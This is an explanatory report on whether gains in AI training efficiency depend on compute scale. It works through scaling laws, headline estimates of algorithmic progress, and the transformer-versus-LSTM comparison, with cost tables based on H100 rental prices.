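# Do gains in AI training efficiency depend on scale? Algorithmic progress and small training budgets

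## Training compute, scaling laws and the headline estimates of progress

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Researchers find better network designs, training procedures and data, and a developer who adopts them can match an older model with less computation. According to a widely quoted estimate, the headline rate, the computation needed falls about threefold a year. Forecasters use this rate to judge how soon a university or a start-up will be able to afford a capability that only the largest companies can afford now. The rate also affects how long a legal rule that applies above a fixed amount of computation will keep covering the models its drafters had in mind.

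Both uses assume that the rate is the same for training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In their experiments, most improvements helped about equally at every size tested, but the largest one helped more in bigger runs. Understanding why this matters requires knowing how to count computation, how performance depends on it, and how researchers arrived at the headline rate.

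### Training compute and its price

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a simple rule gives the training compute C:

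C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute by counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies each of its N parameters by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N. A backward pass through the network then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. This estimate ignores some smaller computations, including one that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. N also excludes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Excluding them hardly matters for a large model, but in a very small one they can be a big share of the total.

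*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Numbers of this size are easier to understand as dollar costs. Developers usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), and many rent them. For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported two prices in mid-October 2026: $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of completed rentals, and a provisional median of $3.53 among advertised rates. The two prices come from different data, so the gap between them doesn't measure the discount that buyers get, but together they give a fair range. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training,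 and real runs lose much of that to waiting and moving data. Assuming a run achieves 40% of the peak, one GPU-hour delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which gives the following costs.

| Training compute | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 7 | $19 | $24.50 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 6,900 | $19,000 | $24,500 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $190,000 | $245,000 |
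| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $19 million | $24.5 million |

One H100 chip can complete a run of 10^19 FLOP in an evening. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take a server with eight H100s about five weeks, and 10^25 would take 10,000 H100s a month. This report counts runs of up to about 10^23 FLOP as small training budgets, while leading models take 10^25 or more. The costs in the table cover one successful run and exclude trial runs, staff and data. All these times and costs assume that chips run at 40% of peak speed, and they would double at 20%.

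The price of using a finished model is a poor guide to progress in training efficiency. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that token prices plunged during 2026 while GPU rental prices rose, and attributed the drop in token prices to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Training can therefore become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper.

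### Loss and the scaling law

Researchers usually measure how well a language model has learned by its loss, the average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3.

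No model can get the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she put the keys on the", several words are reasonable, and a perfect predictor would still have to spread its bets. The part of the loss that no model can remove is the irreducible loss, E. What remains above it shrinks as training compute grows, roughly according to a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the removable part of the loss falls. The law applies when the developer splits each budget sensibly between a bigger model and more text.

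This example uses E = 1.9, the value in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, with α = 0.1 and A = 79.4 chosen for convenience. At 10^19 FLOP, the removable part of the loss is 1.00 and the total loss is 2.90. At 10^22 FLOP, the removable part has halved to 0.50 and the loss is 2.40. The loss falls to 2.30 at 10^23 FLOP and 2.15 at 10^25. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part by about a fifth, so halving it takes roughly a thousand times the compute.

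When scaling exponents are small, a slight improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. In this example, a new method that cuts the removable loss by 5% helps as much as multiplying the training budget by 1.7. For the same reason, small errors in measured loss become large errors in measured efficiency.

Subtracting E and plotting the logarithm of the remaining loss against the logarithm of compute gives a straight line with slope −α. The line is fitted to data, not derived from a theorem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that different experimental regimes can have different slopes and that the law is best treated as a local description. The estimated exponent also depends on what one assumes about E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without an irreducible term and found an exponent of about 0.05, though they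 noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Their exponent describes the whole loss, so it is not comparable to an exponent for the removable part alone.

### Architectures and the compute-equivalent gain

Much of the debate concerns changes in architecture, the basic design of the network. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017, processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, lets each token draw directly on every earlier token in its context, and during training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its total size can grow faster than its compute, and the N in C ≈ 6ND should count only the parameters used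 for each token.

Researchers compare two methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match the old one. If the new method reaches a given loss with half the compute, the gain is 2. The old method is called the reference algorithm, and the gain is defined only relative to a specified one.

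In a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Anson Ho illustrates the idea with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. The old method traces a rising line, and a better method shifts that line to the left because it reaches the same capability with less compute. Multiplying the gain by the compute used gives "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed to reach the same capability. In the worked example above, a gain of 3 at 10^22 FLOP gives an effective compute of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the loss falls from 2.40 to 2.35.

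A single multiplier describes the whole shift only if the old and new lines are parallel. Ho notes that they may not be, so Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute. The two best-known estimates of progress are both single numbers.

### The 44-fold fall in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made the first of these estimates at OpenAI. Their baseline was AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. Their AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images on the ImageNet test. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code with the suggested settings, and counted the compute each used to match that score. They calculated compute by multiplying the FLOP per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number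 of passes.

By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which is a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. GoogLeNet cut it 4.3-fold, two later designs brought the total reduction to 11-fold and then 25-fold, and EfficientNet brought it to 44-fold. GoogLeNet needed more than twice as much compute as AlexNet for each pass through the images, but only an eleventh as many passes. EfficientNet needed both less compute per pass and fewer passes than AlexNet.

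This measurement's strength is that it was direct, with every network trained to the same fixed target, but the result still depends partly on judgement. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. They also changed how the later networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declined during training, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

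The target was also old and easy. Every later network on the list reached it with less compute than AlexNet used, so the 44-fold figure measures progress at a small and shrinking compute budget. Hernandez and Brown found faster improvement in machine translation and the games Go and Dota, but were unsure how far the trends would apply to other tasks.

### The eight-month halving in language models

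The usual source for language models is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 models tested on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-standing collections of English text, from around 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. About 231 of these models had all the details they needed: the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data.

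They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which gives model size and data a term each:

L = E + K/N^p + M/D^q

where K, M, p and q are constants to be fitted. Then they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

The rates a and b measure progress. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model with the same number of parameters and amount of data, the fit attributes the difference to progress over the four years between them. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

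Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this model and tested how well each predicted held-out data. Their preferred version dropped E, which could not be estimated reliably from the data, and explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out data (R² of about 0.91). By this version's estimate, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (usually quoted as 5 to 14). That is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to more than sixfold.

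The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later that year kept the estimate of about eight months but widened the range to between 2 and 22 months, at 90% confidence. A figure of 22 months corresponds to 1.5-fold progress a year, and 2 months to 64-fold, a pace they are sceptical of. Newer estimates have not narrowed the range much.

Extrapolating the trend over the whole period gives the most quoted figure, a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues state it for 2014 to 2023, which implies 3.0-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues restate it for 2012 to 2023, which implies 2.5-fold. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large, or even one of 10,000-fold, in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, and they attribute most of the improvement in language models to that growth.

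In these equations, efficiency depends on time alone. A model from 2020 gets the same multiplier whether its developer used 10^18 FLOP or 10^23, and whichever laboratory built it. In a 2026 essay, Ho calls the assumption of equal methods across laboratories clearly false. Ho and colleagues also tested versions in which the exponents changed over the years, so that the gain would differ between small and large runs. Those versions predicted the data almost as well as the preferred model, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, so the data are weak evidence on whether progress was equally fast at every budget. Larger runs and better methods also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

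Ho and colleagues write that they have no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones, and Epoch AI warns in its summary of the study against naively applying the study's models to small compute budgets. If the 22,000-fold figure did hold for small budgets, a run of 10^19 FLOP in 2023 could match a run of 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP with the methods of 2014. At the lower of the two rental prices, the 2023 run would cost $19 and the 2014 run about $420,000.

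Yet people who use the headline rate to look ahead make the same kind of calculation. At threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 1.2 × 10^23 in four years. The price would drop from $19 million to about $235,000 even if rental prices did not change, and a rule that applies only above 10^25 FLOP would no longer cover the run. This assumes that the rate is the same for every training budget, which may not be true.

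## What it means for an efficiency gain to depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues use a gain function, f(C), to allow for gains that vary with training compute, C. The old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C). For example, if f(10^20) is 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP to match the old method with 10^20 FLOP.

Measuring f at one budget takes several training runs. A researcher trains a model with the old method and compute C, then finds the smallest budget at which the new method reaches the same loss. Dividing C by that budget gives f(C). Both methods need good tuning and a sensible split of compute between model size and amount of training text, since a badly tuned old method can make the new one look more efficient than it is. The comparison has to be repeated at many budgets to show how f changes with scale.

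Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical methods that both double training efficiency at 10^15 FLOP. The scale-independent method also doubles it at 10^25 FLOP, so one test at any budget is enough to measure the gain. The scale-dependent method might multiply efficiency by 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. A researcher with only one test result can't tell which kind of method produced it.

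Many published multipliers are single points of this sort. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated compute-equivalent gains for techniques applied after the main training run. They calculated each gain at the scale the technique's inventors had used. They noted that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, typically helps bigger models more, but they didn't try to quantify this effect.

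### Parallel, steeper and bending curves

The possible shapes of f are easiest to see on the logarithmic graph described earlier, where each scaling law is a straight line that slopes downward. At any given loss, the horizontal distance between the two methods' lines is the logarithm of the gain.

If both methods have the same scaling exponent α, the lines are parallel. Their removable losses are A·C^(−α) for the old method and A'·C^(−α) for the new one. Setting the old loss at C equal to the new loss at C/f gives

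f = (A/A')^(1/α)

and C drops out, so the gain is the same at every budget.

If the new method has a larger exponent, its line falls more steeply, and the two lines keep moving apart after they cross. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by the same factor, which makes f a power of C. In the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho uses this case to explain why estimates of progress are so high. If past innovations made the line steeper, developers who kept scaling up would have gained more and more from them. A new method's line could also be less steep, or it could bend.

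Two curves can approach each other and then separate, so the gain shrinks towards 1 before growing again. The Chinchilla correction has roughly this effect.

### The gain between two power laws

For straight lines with different slopes, the gain function follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose the old method has exponent α, the new one has a larger exponent α', and the two perform equally well at compute Cx. If R is the removable loss at that crossing point, the two scaling laws are

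old method: R·(C/Cx)^(−α)

new method: R·(C/Cx)^(−α')

Let C' be the compute with which the new method matches the old method's run of size C. Setting the two losses equal and cancelling R gives

(C'/Cx)^(−α') = (C/Cx)^(−α)

Raising both sides to the power −1/α' gives C'/Cx = (C/Cx)^(α/α'). The gain is C/C', so

f(C) = (C/Cx)^(1 − α/α')

The formula assumes that both methods have the same irreducible loss. It otherwise requires only the crossing point and the ratio of the exponents.

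In an invented example, the exponents are 0.093 and 0.100 and the lines cross at 10^18 FLOP. The power in the formula is 1 − 0.093/0.100, or 0.07. A budget of 10^20 FLOP is 100 times the crossing point, so the gain is 100^0.07, or about 1.4. At 10^25 FLOP, the gain is (10^7)^0.07, or about 3.1.

The table compares this example with a constant gain of 2 and with a pair of curves that meet at 10^21 FLOP and separate on either side. All the numbers are invented.

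| Old method's compute | Gain, parallel lines | Gain, steeper new line | Gain, converging then diverging curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

A researcher who tested only at 10^22 FLOP would find a gain of 2.0 for the parallel line and 1.9 for the steeper one, and would probably call the two methods equally good. Someone who tested the converging curves at 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP would find a gain of 1.1 both times, and might conclude that the gain was small and constant.

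Projections far beyond the crossing point are also sensitive to small errors in the exponents. If the new method's exponent were 0.098 instead of 0.100, the gain at 10^25 would be 2.3, and if it were 0.102, the gain would be 4.1. With the same errors, the gain at 10^20 would range only from 1.3 to 1.5. The gap between the exponents in this example is modest compared with the one Gundlach and colleagues measured, where the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer.

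### A fixed budget and a fixed capability

A new method can be judged by how much it improves the model a developer can train on a fixed budget, or by how much it reduces the cost of training a model as good as an existing one. People often merge these two measures. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the first the performance effect and the second the access effect. As an example of falling costs, they report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to both cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

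When an efficiency gain doesn't depend on scale, the same number applies to every compute budget and every capability level. With a gain of 3, every developer can train a model that would once have taken three times their compute, and reaching any existing capability takes a third of the compute it used to.

In the invented example, the answers differ. A small developer with 10^20 FLOP can train a model that would have taken 1.4 times as much compute with the old method. A model that used to take 10^25 FLOP now takes 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a 3.1-fold reduction. At the lower of the two H100 rental prices given earlier, its cost falls from $19 million to about $6.2 million. The model that the small developer could already train also gets cheaper, but only from $190 to $138.

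When the efficiency gain grows with compute, the compute needed for high capabilities falls faster than the compute needed for low ones. The large saving doesn't help someone with $190, but it lets a developer with 5 × 10^24 FLOP match the 10^25 model, which was previously out of reach. A university group with 10^20 FLOP should not be told that its budget goes 3.1 times as far. Nor does the group's modest gain imply that the capabilities of leading models will keep requiring as much compute as they do now. That requirement matters for a rule that applies above a fixed amount of compute.

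The same growth widens the gap between large and small developers. A developer with 10^25 FLOP starts with 100,000 times the compute of one with 10^20. Once both adopt the new method, matching their new models with the old method would take 3.4 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP respectively, a ratio of about 240,000. Pilz and colleagues also expect large investors to keep their lead, because better efficiency raises everyone's performance, though they make no claim about the slopes of scaling laws. They attribute unequal gains to secrecy about new algorithms and to custom hardware. With a steeper scaling law, gains would be unequal even if every developer used the same published method on the same chips.

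How much the gap widens depends on whether it is measured in loss or in compute. Suppose the new method follows the scaling law from the earlier worked example. Adopting it lowers the loss from 2.72 to 2.69 at 10^20 FLOP and from 2.18 to 2.15 at 10^25 FLOP. Both developers improve by about 0.03, but the loss curve is much flatter at 10^25 FLOP, so getting the same improvement from scaling alone would take a larger multiple of compute there.

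In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine many benchmarks into a scale on which capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. On this scale, a parallel shift of the line adds the same capability at every budget, while a steeper line adds more at larger budgets. If the old and new lines crossed at 10^18 FLOP, the capability gain at 10^25 FLOP would be 3.5 times the gain at 10^20, because 10^25 is seven factors of ten above the crossing and 10^20 is two. The researchers could not check for such a pattern in real models because they had too few leading models trained at very different budgets.

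Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and Pilz and colleagues point out that in such cases further efficiency gains barely improve the leaders' performance, while smaller developers catch up.

### Whose compute the gain refers to

Gundlach and colleagues state the gain at the old method's compute, while Davidson and colleagues state it at the new method's. Davidson and colleagues take a model trained with compute C, apply the new technique, and estimate the compute C' that would give the same performance without it. The gain is C'/C. One of their cases is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues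 therefore record a gain of more than 20 at Toolformer's compute. Gundlach and colleagues would state the same gain at GPT-3's compute.

The choice is harmless if the gain is constant. If it grows, "the gain at 10^25 FLOP" has two different values. Let g(B) be the gain at the new method's compute B. Solving the earlier equation for the old method's compute gives

g(B) = (B/Cx)^(α'/α − 1)

In the invented example, f(10^25) and g(10^25) differ only slightly, at 3.1 and 3.4. The difference would be much larger at 10^22 FLOP if the exponents were 0.05 and 0.10, with the crossing still at 10^18. Then f(10^22) would be 100, because the new method would need 10^20 FLOP to match the old method's 10^22 run. But g(10^22) would be 10,000, because the old method would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new method's 10^22 run.

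Both numbers are correct, but f measures the reduction in compute needed for a fixed capability, while g measures the benefit to a developer with a fixed budget. Strictly, the small developer's gain in the first example is g(10^20), or 1.41, rather than f(10^20), or 1.38. With the wider gap in exponents, confusing the two causes serious errors. Someone who divided the training compute of an old 10^22 FLOP model by the gain of 10,000 would expect to match that model with 10^18 FLOP, a hundredth of the amount actually needed.

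### Methods that lose in small runs

Below the crossing point, the gain is less than 1. In the first invented example, f(10^16) is 0.72, so the new method needs about 1.4 times as much compute as the old one, and a laboratory that could test only at that scale would discard it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such algorithms exist, and they argue that limits on compute could therefore hold back the discovery of better methods as well as their use. Forethought adds that larger gains are easier to notice. A small gain can be hard to detect when the old method has been carefully tuned, but a method with a potential gain of 1,000 is still clearly better even if a poor implementation achieves only 100.

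Ho suggests two plausible examples from later stages of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and training in long step-by-step reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. The pattern reverses if the new method has the smaller exponent. The power in the formula for f is then negative, and the method does better than the old one below the crossing point and worse above it. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

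Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case, in which better algorithms eventually stop helping a small developer at all. The conventional model multiplies algorithm quality, Q, by training compute, T, to get capability. They replace it with

capability = min(Q, T) × T

so that any quality in excess of T has no effect. In arbitrary units, a developer with T = 10 reaches a capability of 100 whether Q is 10 or 1,000. For a developer with T = 1,000, the same improvement in algorithms raises capability from 10,000 to 1,000,000.

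This model is an illustration and has not been fitted to data. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that progress will always favour large runs. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because compute was growing. If compute stayed scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

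### Where the gain has no value

Sometimes one method can't match the other at any budget. Suppose an old method stops improving at a loss of 2.50, which it reaches with 10^21 FLOP, while a new method reaches 2.50 with 10^20 FLOP and keeps improving. The efficiency gain is tenfold at a loss of 2.50 but undefined at 2.40, because the old method never reaches 2.40. Gundlach and colleagues informally describe such a case as requiring "infinite" compute.

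A plateau in the old method's loss can exaggerate a real gain. If a developer spends 10^23 FLOP on the old method, the loss is still 2.50, and the new method still matches it with 10^20 FLOP. The calculated gain rises from 10 to 1,000 entirely because the old run wasted compute. AlexNet's last passes through its training data were nearly useless and inflated Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in the same way, though far less.

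The new method may be the one that hits a limit. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, a roughly 30-fold gain if one ignores the compute used to train the teacher. But if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation does not let a developer with 10^25 FLOP reach a higher capability than before. Distillation's gain over ordinary training can be large up to about the teacher's level of capability, but is undefined above it.

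## The transformer against the LSTM

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best-measured case of a gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. Their paper first appeared in November 2025. The current version, the second, changes several of the original numbers and cites work from as late as September 2026.

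### Two families of very small models

In the second version, the transformers have between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. The researchers trained all of them on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. They used 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the optimal number under the Chinchilla correction, which ensured that every run passed its most efficient point. For each architecture, they then took the lowest loss any model reached at each level of compute.

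The transformer included refinements made after 2017. The LSTM had a single layer and mostly followed a strong recipe from 2017. LSTM developers of that time relied on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't memorise a small dataset. Web text is too plentiful to memorise, so the researchers turned dropout off, and the loss of a test LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9.

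They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They tried eight learning rates at eleven widths in short trials, each with 5% of the recommended training text. They then fitted a curve relating the best rate to model size and used it to set the rate for the full runs.

Finally, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the results from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

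LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

A third family, transformers with components from 2017, had an exponent of 0.089. Most of the steeper slope therefore came with the original transformer, and later refinements added little to the slope.

### How fast the gain grows

The transformer's measured gain over the LSTM is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017. Forethought's August 2026 assessment called this evidence good but used older figures of about 6, 28 and 91. The revised gain is larger in the smallest runs and smaller at 2017 budgets, so it grows somewhat more slowly with compute than it first appeared to.

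The formula for the gain between two power laws applies directly. The fitted lines cross at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP, far below any run in the experiment, and the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Stated at the LSTM's compute, the gain is

f(C) = (C / (9 × 10^12))^0.28

so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. Stated at the transformer's compute, the power is 0.39 and each tenfold increase multiplies the gain by 2.4. The table shows both, along with the losses that the fits predict.

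| Compute | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Gain at the LSTM's compute | Gain at the transformer's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 | 3,200 |

At 10^18 FLOP, for example, the LSTM reaches a loss of 4.37, which a transformer can reach with 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP, or 1/26 as much compute. But a transformer with 10^18 FLOP reaches a loss of 3.73, and an LSTM would need 9.1 × 10^19 FLOP to match that, or 91 times as much. These gains are approximate because the published fits are rounded. At a loss of 5.3, the rounded fits give a gain of 6.8, while the paper reports 7.9, and the error could be larger further from the data.

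The paper doesn't state the 2017 budget behind the 77-fold gain. According to the fits, the gain reaches that size when the transformer's training budget is about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is equivalent to 5 × 10^19 FLOP for an LSTM.

The gain is small only in extremely small runs, such as one of 10^16 FLOP, which costs about two cents at the rental prices given earlier. For a developer with $19, which buys 10^19 FLOP, the fits imply that switching to transformers was equivalent to having about 220 times the compute. At 10^23 FLOP, the top of the range of small training budgets, the gain is about 7,900 times. If the fits hold, small developers gained a great deal from the transformer, though far less than large ones.

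### Longer contexts, speech and translation

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text with a context of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This is consistent with the LSTM's fixed-size memory, which limits how much of the earlier text it can retain. Predictions also improved faster from earlier to later tokens in larger transformers than in smaller ones, which is one way the transformer's advantage could grow with scale.

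Kaplan and colleagues matched parameters, not compute, so their comparison doesn't yield a compute-equivalent gain. But it raises the question of whether the newer experiment, by Gundlach and colleagues, understated the transformer's advantage on longer text, since its 128-token sequences should suit an LSTM. The newer experiment may also have exaggerated the gap, because it followed the usual practice of cutting off the LSTM's learning signal after 32 tokens. This saves memory but makes it hard for the network to learn links between words further apart.

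The closest thing to an independent replication comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon to predict the next stretch of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries. Both designs approached the same irreducible loss, but the removable loss fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving it took 64 times the compute with LSTMs and 34 times with transformers. The LSTM was better at small model sizes, so the two loss curves crossed much nearer the tested range than they did for text.

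The speech exponents are closer together in relative terms, so the power in the gain formula is 1 − 0.167/0.197, or 0.15, compared with 0.28 for text. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute then multiplies the gain by 1.4 instead of 1.9. If the gain in text started at 7 at 10^16 FLOP but grew at the rate found in speech, it would be about 58 at 10^22 FLOP instead of 340.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides a rougher check from translation, putting the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. The team calculated this from the training compute reported in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, and trained no LSTMs themselves. In one comparison, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as a system trained with 7.7 × 10^19, a ratio of 23. In the other, a larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19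 FLOP against 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52. At those two transformer budgets, Gundlach and colleagues' fits would give gains of about 145- and 310-fold.

These ratios are hard to interpret. The system that used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP was an ensemble of several separately trained convolutional networks, not an LSTM. Against the best earlier single model for translating English into French, *Attention Is All You Need* reports a better score with less than a quarter of the training compute. The paper also estimates compute by multiplying training time by the number of chips and their sustained speed, so its estimate is too high for a network that left its chips partly idle. LSTMs are prone to this because they process text one token at a time. The ratios may also understate the gain, since a transformer that translated better than the old system could have matched it with even less compute. The 20-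 to 50-fold range suggests that the gain was already large at around 10^19 FLOP, but it isn't evidence about how fast the gain grew.

Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as "compute-dependent", meaning that its main benefits appear in large runs. They tested the distinction on smaller changes to transformers with about 50 and 110 million parameters. Two of these changes were forms of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use information from earlier tokens, that use fewer computing resources. Their gains, where 1 is neutral, were 0.67 and 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger one, so the changes went from harmful to roughly neutral.

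Three changes classed as compute-independent had a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model but 1.8 in the larger one, which does not fit that label well. Two model sizes are too few to establish a slope in either case. Each run also stopped after 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger model takes about 600,000.

### Studies that found no change in slope

Earlier research on architectures mostly points the other way. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) covered translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In each field, changes to the architecture and optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) shifted the learning curve but did not change its steepness. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, though, the language comparison was between LSTMs and another kind of recurrent network, the family of designs that read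 text one token at a time. It did not include a transformer.

*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared a standard translation transformer with a transformer-LSTM hybrid and with a transformer of the type used in language models. The scaling exponents hardly changed. Since the hybrid was still partly a transformer, this was a weaker contrast than the one between a transformer and a pure LSTM.

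Both studies measured how loss falls with the amount of training data, and the data exponent alone does not determine the compute exponent. In the scaling law L = E + K/N^p + M/D^q, a developer with a growing budget does best by shrinking the model-size term and the data term at the same rate. If both fall as C^(−α), then N must grow as C^(α/p) and D as C^(α/q). Their product has to grow in line with C, so α/p + α/q = 1, or

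1/α = 1/p + 1/q

If the data exponent q is 0.28 for both designs, the value Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for transformers, then a model-size exponent p of 0.139 gives the transformer's compute exponent of 0.093, and a p of 0.088 gives the LSTM's 0.067. Two designs can therefore learn equally well from extra data and still have different compute exponents if extra parameters help one of them less. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fell behind on later tokens is at least consistent with extra parameters helping LSTMs less.

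Theory also gives reasons to expect equal exponents. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) describes an argument that the exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways examples can vary. If so, the size of the network should not affect the exponent once the network is large enough.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, while architecture changes only the coefficients. In their theory, removable loss falls with the one-third power of both data and model size, which by the rule above gives a compute exponent of one-sixth. If LSTMs had the same exponents, the transformer's gain over them would be the same at every budget.

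Liu and Gore tested the theory on three families of transformers and not on LSTMs, but it suggests one way an LSTM could fall behind. It has separate terms for a network's width and depth, and the depth term shrinks only when the network gets more layers. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM has one layer at every size. If a similar depth term applies to LSTMs, part of the loss would remain however wide the network became, and a straight line fitted through the results would be too flat.

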